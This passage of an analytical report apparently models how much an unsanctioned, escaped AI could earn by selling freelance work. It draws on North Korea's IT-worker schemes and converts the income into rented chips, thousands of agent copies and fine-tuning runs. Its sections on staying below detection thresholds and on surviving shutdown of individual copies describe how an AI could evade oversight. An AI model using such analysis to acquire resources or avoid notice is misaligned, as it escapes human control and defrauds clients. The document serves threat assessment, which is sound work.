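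Some of the decline may have nothing to do with AI. Both companies have pursued larger customers, which may have made them less attractive to small ones, and some clients may have started paying their freelancers directly to avoid platform fees. A general cut in technology budgets is a less likely cause, since Gartner expects spending on IT services to grow in 2026.

### Work that has grown

The growth of AI-related work on Upwork is evidence against a simple decline. Volume from freelancers with AI skills grew by 55% in a year, to $112 million in the third quarter of 2026. Contracts worth $100,000 or more also became more common, as did work fitting AI into clients' operations. A year earlier, Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported a similar finding from Upwork, that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work and creating demand for AI-related jobs.

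Growth in AI-skilled work isn't large enough to make up for the losses elsewhere on Upwork. A 55% rise to $112 million is an increase of about $40 million. Upwork's total volume fell by about $104 million over the same period, so all its other work must have fallen by about $143 million, or 15%. The growth replaced a little over a quarter of that. Even this may overstate the new demand, because a programmer who adds AI to their list of skills might move existing work into the growing category.

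Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School were also less pessimistic. A Knowledge at Wharton article reported that demand for freelancers was holding steady and quoted a researcher who doubted that freelance work was under existential threat. Upwork described the replacement of freelancers by AI as "real, but limited and transitional". Neither description fits the platforms' 2026 results well, though both may have been reasonable when written.

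Demand for generative AI and creative work seems to have risen as prices fell. The number of such contracts on Upwork grew by 90% in the year to early 2026, while their average value fell by 13%, according to Huxiu, so total spending on them rose by about 65%. These figures don't establish that *e* is far above 1, because clients were also discovering a new kind of service and would probably have ordered more of it at the old price. The fall in average value could also come from smaller jobs.

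Much of the growing work is hard for an unknown seller to win. Nearly half of the AI-related IT and networking posts on Upwork ask for expert-level experience, and a $100,000 contract usually goes to someone the client has good reason to trust. The growth therefore adds more to the platforms' totals than to the work an unsanctioned AI could compete for.

### Choosing a price factor

The price factor should include only price falls that the spending figures don't already reflect. Upwork's and Fiverr's totals run to September 2026, so earlier price cuts and lost orders have already reduced them, and including those losses in the factor would count them twice.

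Estimates for later years need a new spending figure. If Upwork's volume fell by another 10% and Fiverr's by another 25%, clients would spend about $4.2 billion on the two sites in the year to September 2027, down from $4.8 billion. Since the spending figure already includes this drop, including it in the price factor too would count it twice.

A further 15% fall in market prices seems reasonable for the middle estimate. It is close to the 13% fall in the average value of generative AI contracts, and it allows for more price-cutting than the nearly equal hourly rates in OpenAI's study suggest. The AI's own effect on prices, with *e* and *f* both equal to 1, comes on top of this.

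The low estimate uses a factor of 0.35 because a client would pay $140 to get the $400 job done without a seller. This factor is the same at every share because clients' own costs set the price. The high estimate uses a factor of 1, assuming that extra orders make up for any fall in price.

| AI's share of the market | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1 |
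| 20% | 0.35 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1 |

In the middle column, raising the AI's market share from 1% to 5% lowers the factor by only 0.02, while the assumed market-wide fall in prices lowers it by 0.15 before the AI sells anything.

The factor can exceed 1 if demand is elastic enough. With an *e* of 1.5, a 15% price fall would raise total spending by about 8%, which is small next to the uncertainty in the open and deliverable shares. A fall to 0.35 of the original price would raise spending by 69%. But prices would fall that far mainly because clients could run the models themselves, so much of the extra money would go to AI developers rather than to freelance sellers.

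## Judging how large a share could be taken before it draws attention

The capture share, the fraction of open and deliverable work that one actor wins, is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, because nobody has documented an unsanctioned AI selling remote work on a large scale. The closest measured case is that of North Korean programmers, who have sold remote work to foreign companies under other names since at least 2017, despite United Nations sanctions against it. They probably earn a few hundred million dollars a year, which is at most about 5% of the value of the work they could have competed for.

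### What North Korea's IT workers earn

Two international bodies have estimated how much North Korea's IT workers earn. The UN Panel of Experts monitored sanctions on North Korea until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024. According to Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year*, the panel counted about 3,000 IT workers abroad and 1,000 at home, who together earned $250 million to $600 million a year. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. Its report *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) puts the workers' income in 2024 at $350 million to $800 million (the DPRK is North Korea).

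The ranges differ because the two bodies disagree about the size of the business, not because income grew. MSMT believes income fell modestly in 2024.

| Estimate | Workers | Yearly income | Income per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel, reported in 2024 | about 4,000 | $250–600 million | $62,500–150,000 |
| MSMT, for 2024 | 1,450–3,200 | $350–800 million | $109,000–552,000 |
| US Treasury, for 2024 | not given | nearly $800 million | |

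*Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, from March 2026, gives the Treasury's figure without explaining how it was calculated. The figure matches the top of MSMT's range, and the United States belongs to MSMT, so it is probably the same estimate without the lower end. MSMT doesn't publish a calculation either and attributes its range to information from member governments.

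MSMT's figures for workers, earnings and total income don't fit together well. It counts 1,000 to 2,000 IT workers abroad in early 2025, most of them in China, and 450 to 1,200 in North Korea. At the average earnings it reports, $10,000 a month per worker, they would make $174 million to $384 million a year, and only the top of that range reaches the bottom of MSMT's income range. To earn $800 million at that rate, North Korea would need about 6,700 workers. MSMT calls its headcount conservative, and China sent some workers home during 2024, so the true number for that year may have been higher.

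The $10,000 figure is also uncertain. The 2025 report gives it as both the average wage and the minimum monthly quota for each worker. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) cites the same earlier report for the statement that IT workers in Russia and China may earn "up to" $10,000 a month.

A court case supports an average of close to $10,000 a month per worker. In December 2024, US prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans and alleged that their two companies, with at least 130 IT workers, had made at least $88 million in about six years. That is nearly $15 million a year, or about $9,400 a month for each worker.

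Some workers earn far more. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *N. Korea* (2024) summarizes a UN Panel report that put monthly earnings at $15,000 to $60,000. If all 4,000 workers the panel counted had earned that much, they would have made between $720 million and $2.9 billion a year, well above the panel's total, so the range probably describes the most successful workers.

Estimates for North Korean labor of all kinds make the IT figures look too high. MSMT estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans working abroad earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. If IT workers alone had brought in nearly that much, the tens of thousands of others would have brought in almost nothing, yet MSMT's figures for Russia alone imply $113 million to $225 million in wages. The two reports may count different things. The later one covers work abroad, so it may exclude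 IT workers based in North Korea, and it seems to count what the government receives, which is 80% to 90% of wages. The UN Panel's figures had a similar problem. NK News reported a single member state's estimate of $500 million for 100,000 workers in all trades, which was lower than the top of the panel's range for IT workers alone.

Some of the money wasn't payment for work. MSMT describes workers who sold personal data from clients' systems, and others who threatened to release a former employer's files. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) criticizes MSMT for treating IT work as part of North Korea's hacking program, because this can obscure how the IT work operates as a business. The large cryptocurrency thefts, however, are in a separate total, which came to $1.19 billion in 2024, more than the highest estimate for IT work.

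No newer estimate for IT workers alone seems to exist. In October 2026, CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme* described the proceeds only as "hundreds of millions of dollars". A range of $174 million to $800 million covers both the wage calculation and the official estimates.

### The share of the market they won

North Korean workers' observed share of the market depends on which market their income came from. They have sold freelance work through Upwork and Freelancer.com, but they have also held contract positions and ordinary jobs at companies. MSMT doesn't divide the income among these.

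| Market | Yearly spending | Share at $174 million | Share at $350 million | Share at $800 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance platforms | $10 billion | 1.7% | 3.5% | 8% |
| Open programming, data, writing and translation work | about $16.5 billion | 1.1% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| All open work | $33 billion | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Freelance platforms and IT staffing together | $138 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

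The second row is the closest to the capture share in the formula, because it counts only work that is open to a stranger and that these workers can mostly do. It gives a share of 1% to 5%, which is probably too high because much of North Korea's income came from payroll jobs, which the middle estimate of open work excludes. If half of that income came from payroll jobs, the share falls to between 0.5% and 2.4%.

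The spending figures are for 2025 and 2026 and the income figure is for 2024, but this difference matters much less than the uncertainty in the open share. If open spending were $13 billion, the low end of its range, instead of $33 billion, North Korea's share of it would be two and a half times as large.

### Years of warnings

North Korea's IT worker business ran for about five years before most employers heard of it. The scheme in the December 2024 indictment began in 2017. Specialists noticed early. The Treasury sanctioned the scheme's two companies in 2018, and North Korea Tech's *Hundreds of North Korea IT workers abroad earning money* described a UN Panel report on programmers whose wages paid for weapons. But the US State, Treasury and Justice Departments didn't issue their joint advisory to companies until May 2022.

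MSMT estimates that the business was still earning hundreds of millions of dollars two years after the advisory. Governments were still issuing warnings in July 2026, when the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) noted in an alert that they had done so repeatedly.

Enforcement operations have become larger. In October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests, searches of more than 40 sites in Texas and the seizure of about 187 devices. Prosecutors said the two people arrested had helped North Koreans earn just over $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). That averages about $43,000 per company, or roughly four months' pay at $10,000 a month.

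An Arizona woman was sentenced in 2025 to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers earn more than $17 million from over 300 companies. Microsoft suspended 3,000 email accounts that it linked to the workers. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) reports that Argentina froze some assets and Pakistan opened a court case.

All these actions seem to have reduced the income only slightly, and the modest fall that MSMT reports for 2024 may have other causes. The main reason for the small effect is probably that most of the workers live in China or North Korea, where American police can't arrest them. MSMT's members gave China details of four groups of workers in 2024, and China hasn't indicated that it acted on this information. So an actor can keep earning after it draws public attention, at least when a government protects it.

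### One percent of Upwork

Even one percent of Upwork's yearly volume is about $39 million, or what some 7,200 average clients spend in a year at $5,418 each. To earn that much at $400 a job, an AI would have to complete 97,000 jobs a year, or 266 a day.

Upwork doesn't publish what its largest agencies earn, but a hypothetical agency with 100 people, each billing 1,500 hours a year at $40 an hour, would take in $6 million. The AI would need as much business as six or seven such agencies.

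Whether anyone noticed would depend partly on how concentrated the sales were. If one account earned $39 million, Upwork's staff would surely look into it, if only to keep such a valuable seller. The same sum spread across many accounts would be less obvious, but Upwork would have to verify and pay each of them, and a link between any two could expose both. The sales would also be easier to notice in a small category of work. Where clients spend $200 million a year, $39 million is nearly a fifth of the total, and competing freelancers would notice that they were losing jobs.

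Complaints would grow with the number of jobs. If clients accepted half of the AI's attempts, as in the middle cost estimate, 97,000 successful jobs would come with 97,000 failures. Even if only one in ten of those clients complained, Upwork would receive about 27 complaints a day. An 80% acceptance rate would cut the failures to about 24,000. North Korea's workers probably caused fewer complaints per dollar earned. A programmer who earns $40,000 from one four-month job has one client to satisfy, while an AI earning the same amount from small jobs would have 100.

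Payments leave records even when clients are happy with the work. In the March 2026 sanctions, the Treasury Department named a Vietnamese businessman who had converted about $2.5 million for North Koreans over two years. It also acted against a group in Laos over several dozen payments totaling little more than $70,000. In October, it accused two Russians of each handling about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for the same North Korean company, according to *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026).

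The $70,000 is less than 0.002% of what clients spend on Upwork in a year. A seller that small would never stand out by its size, but investigators were already looking for North Koreans and had reason to follow small payments. They would have the same reason to follow small payments to an unsanctioned AI that governments knew about. No market share is low enough to guarantee that a seller goes unnoticed, though one that nobody is looking for might grow quite large before it draws attention.

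### How an AI would differ from North Korea

An AI's main advantage would be the number of workers it could supply. North Korea has to train each programmer for years, and MSMT counts no more than 3,200 of them. An AI with enough computing power could run that many copies at once, working in any language at any hour. Police also can't arrest a copy or persuade it to testify, and shutting one down leaves the others running.

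An AI would not necessarily cost less to run than North Korean IT workers cost their government. The workers may keep as little as 5% to 10% of what they earn. In the middle cost estimate, an AI spends $100 on computing for each $400 job, or 25% of the price.

More workers also increase income only if clients will hire them. MSMT found that workers at one North Korean company could often hold more than one job at a time. This suggests that they had hours to spare, and that their income was limited more by how many jobs they could win than by how much work they could do.

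An AI would be worse off than North Korea's IT workers in several other ways. It has no human to send when a client asks to meet in person, and no state behind it. North Korea houses and supervises its workers, and MSMT found that at least fifteen Chinese banks had handled money from its IT work or its thefts. When a platform closes an account and keeps the balance, an AI has no legal standing to dispute the decision. North Korean workers can't easily go to court either, but their government can absorb the loss and feed them while they look for other work, whereas an AI that couldn't pay for its computing power would have to stop.

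The copies would also resemble each other more than 3,000 different people would. If a platform learned to recognize one copy's habits or mistakes, it could look for the same signs in other accounts.

Governments would probably respond faster to an AI, too. North Korea's workers were for years a problem for sanctions specialists, and many employers were slow to believe they might have hired one. After the AI break-ins of summer 2026, the discovery that an unsanctioned AI was earning millions of dollars would be front-page news. The AI's developer, the companies renting out chips and the platforms would all have strong reasons to act within days, and no government would stand in their way unless the AI's computers were in a country that refused to help.

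Using North Korea as the comparison also makes the estimate of what an AI could earn somewhat optimistic. North Korea's operation is the largest known of its kind, and people who tried something similar and failed early left no estimates. A larger undiscovered operation may exist, but one earning several hundred million dollars a year would have had to avoid complaints and payment investigations for a long time.

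### Choosing a capture share

The capture share has to be an average over the whole year. An AI that won 4% of the work for three months and then lost every account would have a share of 1%. A high peak share could therefore add little to an AI's yearly income.

The three estimates below are judgements. Each dollar amount is the estimated share multiplied by about $11.6 billion, which is the middle estimate of open spending ($33 billion) times the middle deliverable share (35%). The amounts are at current prices, before platform fees and computing costs.

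| | Capture share | Yearly sales | Jobs a day, at $400 each | North Korean workers who would earn as much, at $10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | $12 million | 79 | about 100 |
| Middle | 1% | $116 million | 790 | about 960 |
| High | 5% | $578 million | 4,000 | about 4,800 |

In the low case of 0.1%, the AI earns slightly less than the 130 workers in the December 2024 indictment, who made nearly $15 million a year. This would fit an AI that keeps losing accounts and starting again. An AI that platforms caught within a few weeks would earn even less, so 0.1% isn't a lower bound.

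The middle share is near the bottom of North Korea's observed range. An AI could run extra copies of itself, which is a reason to set the share higher, but its lack of human helpers and a protecting state seems more important, especially once someone discovers what it is. Any middle figure from 0.3% to 3% would be defensible.

The high share, 5%, puts the AI's sales at about the midpoint of MSMT's range for North Korea's entire IT business. It assumes that the AI's advantages make up for everything it lacks and that it stays in business all year. When the open and deliverable shares are also at their high values, 5% is several times North Korea's income. To take a larger share, an AI with no legal identity would have to outsell a government that has been in this business for almost a decade, and by an even wider margin. A 20% share isn't impossible, but it would probably require platforms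 to knowingly tolerate the AI, or a change in the law that let it trade openly.

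## Combining the steps into low, middle and high estimates

With the middle value at every step, an unsanctioned AI would sell about $99 million of work a year and keep about $50 million after costs. It would keep about $35,000 with every low value and $1.9 billion with every high value, but both extremes are very unlikely. A more realistic range for yearly sales is $5 million to $690 million.

The deliverable share needs rechecking because Fable 5.2 does have a published score on the Remote Labor Index. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the score as 41.3% in November, compared with roughly 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The middle estimate used an assumed 25% for design, video, audio and drawing. Raising that to 41.3% increases the overall deliverable share from 35% to 39%, and the AI's sales from $99 million to $110 million.

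The calculations below keep 35%, which suits an AI running on one of the two weaker models. Some evidence also counts against a much higher figure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### The middle case

Off-platform services need one step before the formula, because each kind has its own open share. In billions of dollars, small direct contracts, IT staffing, other IT services and other digitally delivered exports contribute:

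$$140 \times 0.10 + 128 \times 0.02 + 1{,}429 \times 0.005 + 4{,}040 \times 0.001 \approx 27.7$$

That is about 0.5% of the $5,737 billion that clients spend on these services. The formula then gives gross income, in millions of dollars, for freelance platforms, microtasks and training data, and off-platform services:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.50 \times 0.35 \times 0.01 \times 0.85 \approx 14.9$$

$$4{,}500 \times 0.10 \times 0.35 \times 0.01 \times 0.85 \approx 1.3$$

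$$27{,}745 \times 0.35 \times 0.01 \times 0.85 \approx 82.5$$

These add up to $98.8 million. Selling costs take 20% of it. On platforms this is the take rate, and elsewhere it stands in for agency commissions and the expense of finding clients. (It is too harsh on training data, where most of the spending figure is already workers' pay, but that row is tiny.)

Computing costs $100 for each job that used to sell for $400, or 25% of the old price. A fall in the price of the work doesn't make the computing any cheaper, so this 25% applies to the $116.2 million that the work would have fetched before the price cut:

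$$98.8 \times 0.80 - 116.2 \times 0.25 \approx 50.0$$

The table gives the same calculation for all three cases, with spending in billions of dollars and income and costs in millions.

| Case and market | Spending | Open share | Deliverable share | Capture share | Price factor | Gross income | Costs | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | | | | | | | | |
| Freelance platforms | 5 | 30% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
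| Microtasks and training data | 4.5 | 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Off-platform services | 5,737 | 0.17% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Total | | | | | | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.035 |
| **Middle** | | | | | | | | |
| Freelance platforms | 10 | 50% | 35% | 1% | 0.85 | 14.9 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Microtasks and training data | 4.5 | 10% | 35% | 1% | 0.85 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Off-platform services | 5,737 | 0.48% | 35% | 1% | 0.85 | 82.5 | 40.8 | 41.8 |
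| Total | | | | | | 98.8 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| **High** | | | | | | | | |
| Freelance platforms | 15 | 70% | 60% | 5% | 1 | 315 | 75 | 240 |
| Microtasks and training data | 4.5 | 20% | 60% | 5% | 1 | 27 | 6 | 21 |
| Off-platform services | 5,737 | 1.25% | 60% | 5% | 1 | 2,159 | 513 | 1,646 |
| Total | | | | | | 2,501 | 594 | 1,907 |

The high case counts $4 billion of payroll jobs as open and assumes that computing costs only $15 per accepted job. The deliverable and capture shares are the same for every market, because neither the tests nor the North Korean evidence separates work sold on platforms from work sold elsewhere. This is a real weakness, since an AI that never won a client outside platforms and microtask sites would have sales of only $16 million in the middle case and would keep about $8 million.

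The three totals are estimates of what one actor would earn, and they fall below the strict ceiling. In the middle case, that ceiling is $11.6 billion, which is what a single seller would take in if it won every open job it could deliver, at current prices.

### Why the full range is too wide

The high case's gross income is about 6,000 times the low case's. An estimate would land at either end only if it were badly wrong about open spending, the deliverable share, the capture share and the price factor, all in the same direction. If each low value has a one-in-twenty chance of being too high, and the four errors are independent, the chance that all four true values fall below their lows is one in 160,000.

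Working in logarithms gives a better range because it turns multiplication into addition, and independent errors partly cancel when added. The calculation assumes a 90% chance that each input's true value lies between its low and high estimates. It also makes the cautious assumption that the errors in all the markets' open shares go in the same direction, so open spending ranges from $11.6 billion to $83.4 billion.

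The low capture share is a tenth of the middle one, and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30. The corresponding distances are 1.05 for open spending, 1.25 for the deliverable share and 0.89 for the price factor. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\sqrt{1.05^2 + 1.25^2 + 2.30^2 + 0.89^2} \approx 2.96 \qquad e^{2.96} \approx 19$$

So the low end is about a nineteenth of $99 million, or $5 million. On the high side the distances are shorter:

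$$\sqrt{0.92^2 + 0.54^2 + 1.61^2 + 0.16^2} \approx 1.94 \qquad e^{1.94} \approx 7$$

Seven times $99 million is about $690 million. The lows are further from the middle than the highs are, so the AI would be more likely to earn less than $99 million than more, and the median is probably nearer $60 million. The method doesn't work for net income, which can be negative.

Some of the errors are linked in ways that narrow the range. The capture share is calculated by dividing North Korea's income by the open work its programmers could do. If there is less open work than the middle estimate assumes, North Korea must have won a larger share of it, so the two errors offset each other.

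Price and computing cost are also linked. The low price factor of 0.35 assumes that a client could do a $400 job without a seller for $140, of which $100 is computing. If computing cost $300 instead, the client would spend $340, and clients' ability to do the job themselves would not push the price below that. The low case therefore uses $100 for computing, because the lowest price is inconsistent with the highest computing cost.

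Other links between the steps widen the range. For example, if platforms and clients became careless about whom they hired, the open share and the capture share would probably rise together.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time, and leaving the rest at their middle values, gives the following results.

| Input changed | From low to high | Gross income | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
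| Capture share | 0.1% to 5% | $10–494 million | $5–250 million |
| Open share of off-platform work | 0.17% to 1.25% | $46–230 million | $23–117 million |
| Deliverable share | 10% to 60% | $28–169 million | $14–86 million |
| Price factor | 0.35 to 1 | $41–116 million | $3–64 million |
| Spending on freelance platforms | $5 billion to $15 billion | $91–106 million | $46–54 million |
| Open share of freelance platforms | 30% to 70% | $93–105 million | $47–53 million |
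| Computing cost per accepted job | $300 to $15 | $99 million | loss of $8 million to gain of $75 million |

The capture share has by far the largest effect on the estimates. The open share of off-platform work has the second-largest effect in dollars, though the deliverable share changes gross income by a factor of six, compared with five for the open share.

The ranking changes for net income. A price factor of 0.35 removes 93% of the middle case's profit, and a computing cost of $300 removes all of it, so an AI facing that cost would do better to stop selling. Whether the work is profitable therefore depends mainly on prices and computing costs, while the capture share determines how much a profitable seller could make.

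Spending on freelance platforms is the best-documented input but one of the least important. If the $10 billion figure were wrong by half, the estimate of the AI's sales would change by less than 8%. Better figures from private platforms would improve the result very little, while a survey of how often small businesses hire strangers for digital work would help far more.

### Comparison with North Korea

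The middle estimate of $99 million is well below the $174 million to $800 million a year that North Korea's IT workers seem to earn. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the two figures include.

The latest official range for what North Korea's programmers earn starts at $350 million. If half of that came from payroll jobs, which the middle case treats as closed, $175 million remains. A 15% fall in prices would reduce that to $149 million. The programmers can also do most of the roughly $16.5 billion of open programming, data, writing and translation work, while the AI can deliver only $11.6 billion of open work of all kinds. Adjusting for this difference leaves $104 million, close to the middle estimate.

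This agreement is partly expected, because the 1% capture share came from the same North Korean evidence. It shows that the arithmetic is consistent, but not that an AI would do as well as North Korea. If North Korea earned $800 million, the same adjustments would put a comparable operation's earnings at $238 million, more than twice the middle estimate.

The comparison is more useful for judging the extremes. The low case, $0.4 million in sales, is what three or four North Korean programmers bring in over a year at $10,000 a month each, so it describes an AI that barely operates. The high case, $2.5 billion in sales, is about three times the highest official estimate for the whole North Korean programme. At $400 a job, the AI would have to satisfy 17,000 clients a day to reach that total.

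### How the estimate ages

Suppose the deliverable share rises to 60% and spending on freelance platforms falls by half, with everything else as in the middle case. Platform income falls from $14.9 million to $12.8 million, because the gain in ability doesn't quite make up for the lost spending. Off-platform income rises from $82.5 million to $141 million.

| | Gross income | Net income |
|---|---|---|
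| Middle case | $99 million | $50 million |
| Deliverable share of 60%, platform spending halved | $157 million | $79 million |
| The same, with all other open spending halved too | $85 million | $43 million |
| Deliverable share of 60%, platform spending halved, price factor of 0.35 | $64 million | $6 million |

The second row is probably too favourable to the AI. Anything that halved spending on platforms would probably also reduce spending on small direct contracts, which cover much the same work.

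The deliverable share could reach 60% well before platform spending halves. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months. At the rates of decline in the third quarter of 2026, Upwork's volume would take more than six years to halve, and Fiverr's marketplace revenue would take about two and a half years. Fiverr's managers expect weak web traffic to continue into 2027, according to Edgeman, so the decline in its marketplace revenue may not end soon.

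As better AI makes work cheaper, the ceiling rises if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

One AI's income can rise even while the ceiling falls, because the AI can do a larger part of the work. Going from 35% to 60% multiplies its sales by 1.71. If prices fall to 0.35 of their present level, the combined effect on gross income is

$$1.71 \times 0.35^{\,1-e}$$

The AI's gross income would rise if the elasticity *e* is above about 0.49. At 0.49, it would earn the same gross income as before but do nearly three times as much work, so its profit would fall unless computing became much cheaper.

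Cheaper computing helps less than it seems to, because clients get it too. If computing costs *c* per accepted job, a client who values an hour of effort at $40 will pay a seller at most *c* + 40 dollars. After a 20% fee and its own computing, the AI keeps

$$0.8(c + 40) - c = 32 - 0.2c$$

Even if computing were free, the AI would keep only $32 a job. The middle case's 290,000 jobs would then bring in about $9 million a year, a fifth of the middle estimate, and clients would be paying only for the hour the AI saved them.

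The platforms' results suggest an elasticity below 1 for simple freelance work. Upwork reported in August 2026 that such work was still moving toward automation, and Upwork's total volume was falling. Its volume from AI-related work grew by more than 22% over the year to the second quarter. Spending can therefore also rise as AI improves, but mostly on work that an unknown seller would struggle to win. For work that an unknown seller could win, better AI is probably lowering the ceiling.

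### Signs of a bad estimate

An estimate of income is certainly wrong if it exceeds everything clients spend in the market. For example, a hundred thousand copies of an AI, each earning a $50,000 salary, would make $5 billion a year, more than clients spend on Upwork and Fiverr combined.

Applying the same open share to every market causes errors of a similar size. Half of freelance platform spending may be open to a stranger, but using 50% for other IT services would count $715 billion of contracts as open and add $2.1 billion to sales in the middle case.

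An estimate can also go wrong by using a benchmark score in place of several factors. Multiplying Fable 5.2's 41.3% by the platforms' $10 billion gives $4.1 billion, but this assumes that every job is open to the AI and that it wins every job it can do. Hinchcliffe warns against the related mistake of reading the score as the percentage of the world's jobs that AI will eliminate.

An estimate that leaves out costs can be misleading even if it looks reasonable. Costs are about half of gross income in the middle case and 91% in the low case. At 91%, an AI with $400,000 in sales would keep about $36,000, which is less than many of the freelancers it competed with would keep.

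## Comparing the income with the price of computing power and influence

In the middle estimate, an unsanctioned AI keeps about $50 million a year, enough to rent about 2,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that many companies use to train and run AI models. It could run thousands of agents on them, but $50 million is only 7% of what the largest known training run would cost at current rental prices. In the low estimate, the AI keeps $35,000, enough to rent one chip, and in the high estimate it keeps $1.9 billion, enough to rent about 79,000.

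### What a chip costs to rent

The price of computing power depends heavily on the seller. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for renting an H100 chip in mid-October. An index of actual deals with "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, stood at $2.74 per chip per hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. The large cloud companies charge far more. Laurent's *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026) found that a server with eight H100s cost $55.04 an hour from Amazon and $88.49 from Google, or $6.88 and $11.06 per chip.

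Newer chips cost several times as much to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 per GPU-hour in late November and the B300 at $10.85.

| Chip and price | Per GPU-hour | One chip for a year | Chips for $1 million a year | For $50 million | For $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, actual deals | $2.74 | $24,000 | 42 | 2,080 | 20,800 |
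| H100, median advertised | $3.53 | $30,900 | 32 | 1,620 | 16,200 |
| H100, Amazon | $6.88 | $60,300 | 17 | 830 | 8,300 |
| B200 | $9.52 | $83,400 | 12 | 600 | 6,000 |
| B300 | $10.85 | $95,000 | 11 | 530 | 5,300 |

Memory often limits how large a model a chip can run. A B300 costs four times as much as an H100 but has only 3.6 times the memory, so the H100 provides slightly more memory per dollar. The calculations below use $2.74 because a lower price buys more chips, and the aim is to estimate a ceiling. A buyer with no history would probably pay the advertised price or more.

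GPU rental prices have been rising. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 in October and its B300 price from $7.85 to $9.50, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 between October 2024 and November 2026, though some of that rise may come from more expensive models joining the listings. Chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60.

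An AI with enough money might still be unable to get chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) compared looking for them early that year to booking a seat on the last flight out. A rental company with a waiting list can choose its customers, and it has little reason to choose one that can't prove its identity.

### From one copy to thousands

The largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have around a trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up 500 GB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, so it can run such a model, for about $192,000 a year.

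The low estimate's $35,000 would rent the server for 67 days. That is what remains after the AI has spent about $290,000 on computing for its jobs, which is more than a year's rent on the server. So even in the low case, the AI could keep a large model running as long as the model was busy with paid work. If the work ran out, the AI could switch to a smaller model. A model with 120 billion parameters fits on a single H100, which the $35,000 would rent for a year with $11,000 left over.

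An AI could spend even less by buying answers from a hosting company instead of renting chips. The system that Qu and colleagues cite costs about a dollar an hour, or about $8,760 for a year of continuous use.

Running thousands of agents costs less than running thousands of servers, because many agents can share one set of weights. The eight-chip server has about 140 GB of memory left after the model is loaded. An agent working on a large program or a long document might need 5 to 10 GB of its own, so between 14 and 28 agents could run at once. At 20 agents per server, each agent costs about $9,600 a year.

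| Yearly rent | Eight-chip servers | Agents running at once |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5 | 100 |
| $50 million | 260 | 5,200 |
| $500 million | 2,600 | 52,000 |

In the middle case, the AI could run about 5,200 agents on its profit, in addition to those doing the paid work. That is a large organisation by human standards, but a very small part of the world's AI. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the range as 33 million to 171 million, so the 5,200 would be fewer than one in 6,000.

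Karnofsky's scenario, in which a human-level AI runs as several hundred million copies, assumes that the AI can use the computers that trained it. Renting computing power for 300 million agents at $9,600 each would cost $2.9 trillion a year. An AI that rented its computers with freelance income would have to start with far fewer copies.

### Changing a model and training a new one

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new examples, can be very cheap. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert computing into dollars like this:

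$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, which is 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> for an H100. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for ordinary training.

A common rule for estimating the number of operations in training is to multiply the parameters in use by the number of tokens (the word fragments the model reads), then by six. Many trillion-parameter models use only about 32 billion parameters for each token, so training on a billion tokens would take 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. At 25% utilization, that is 216 GPU-hours, or about $590. The job would need about 200 chips at once to hold everything in memory, but only for about an hour. Real projects also include failed attempts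 and tests, but even the low income estimate could cover dozens of runs this size.

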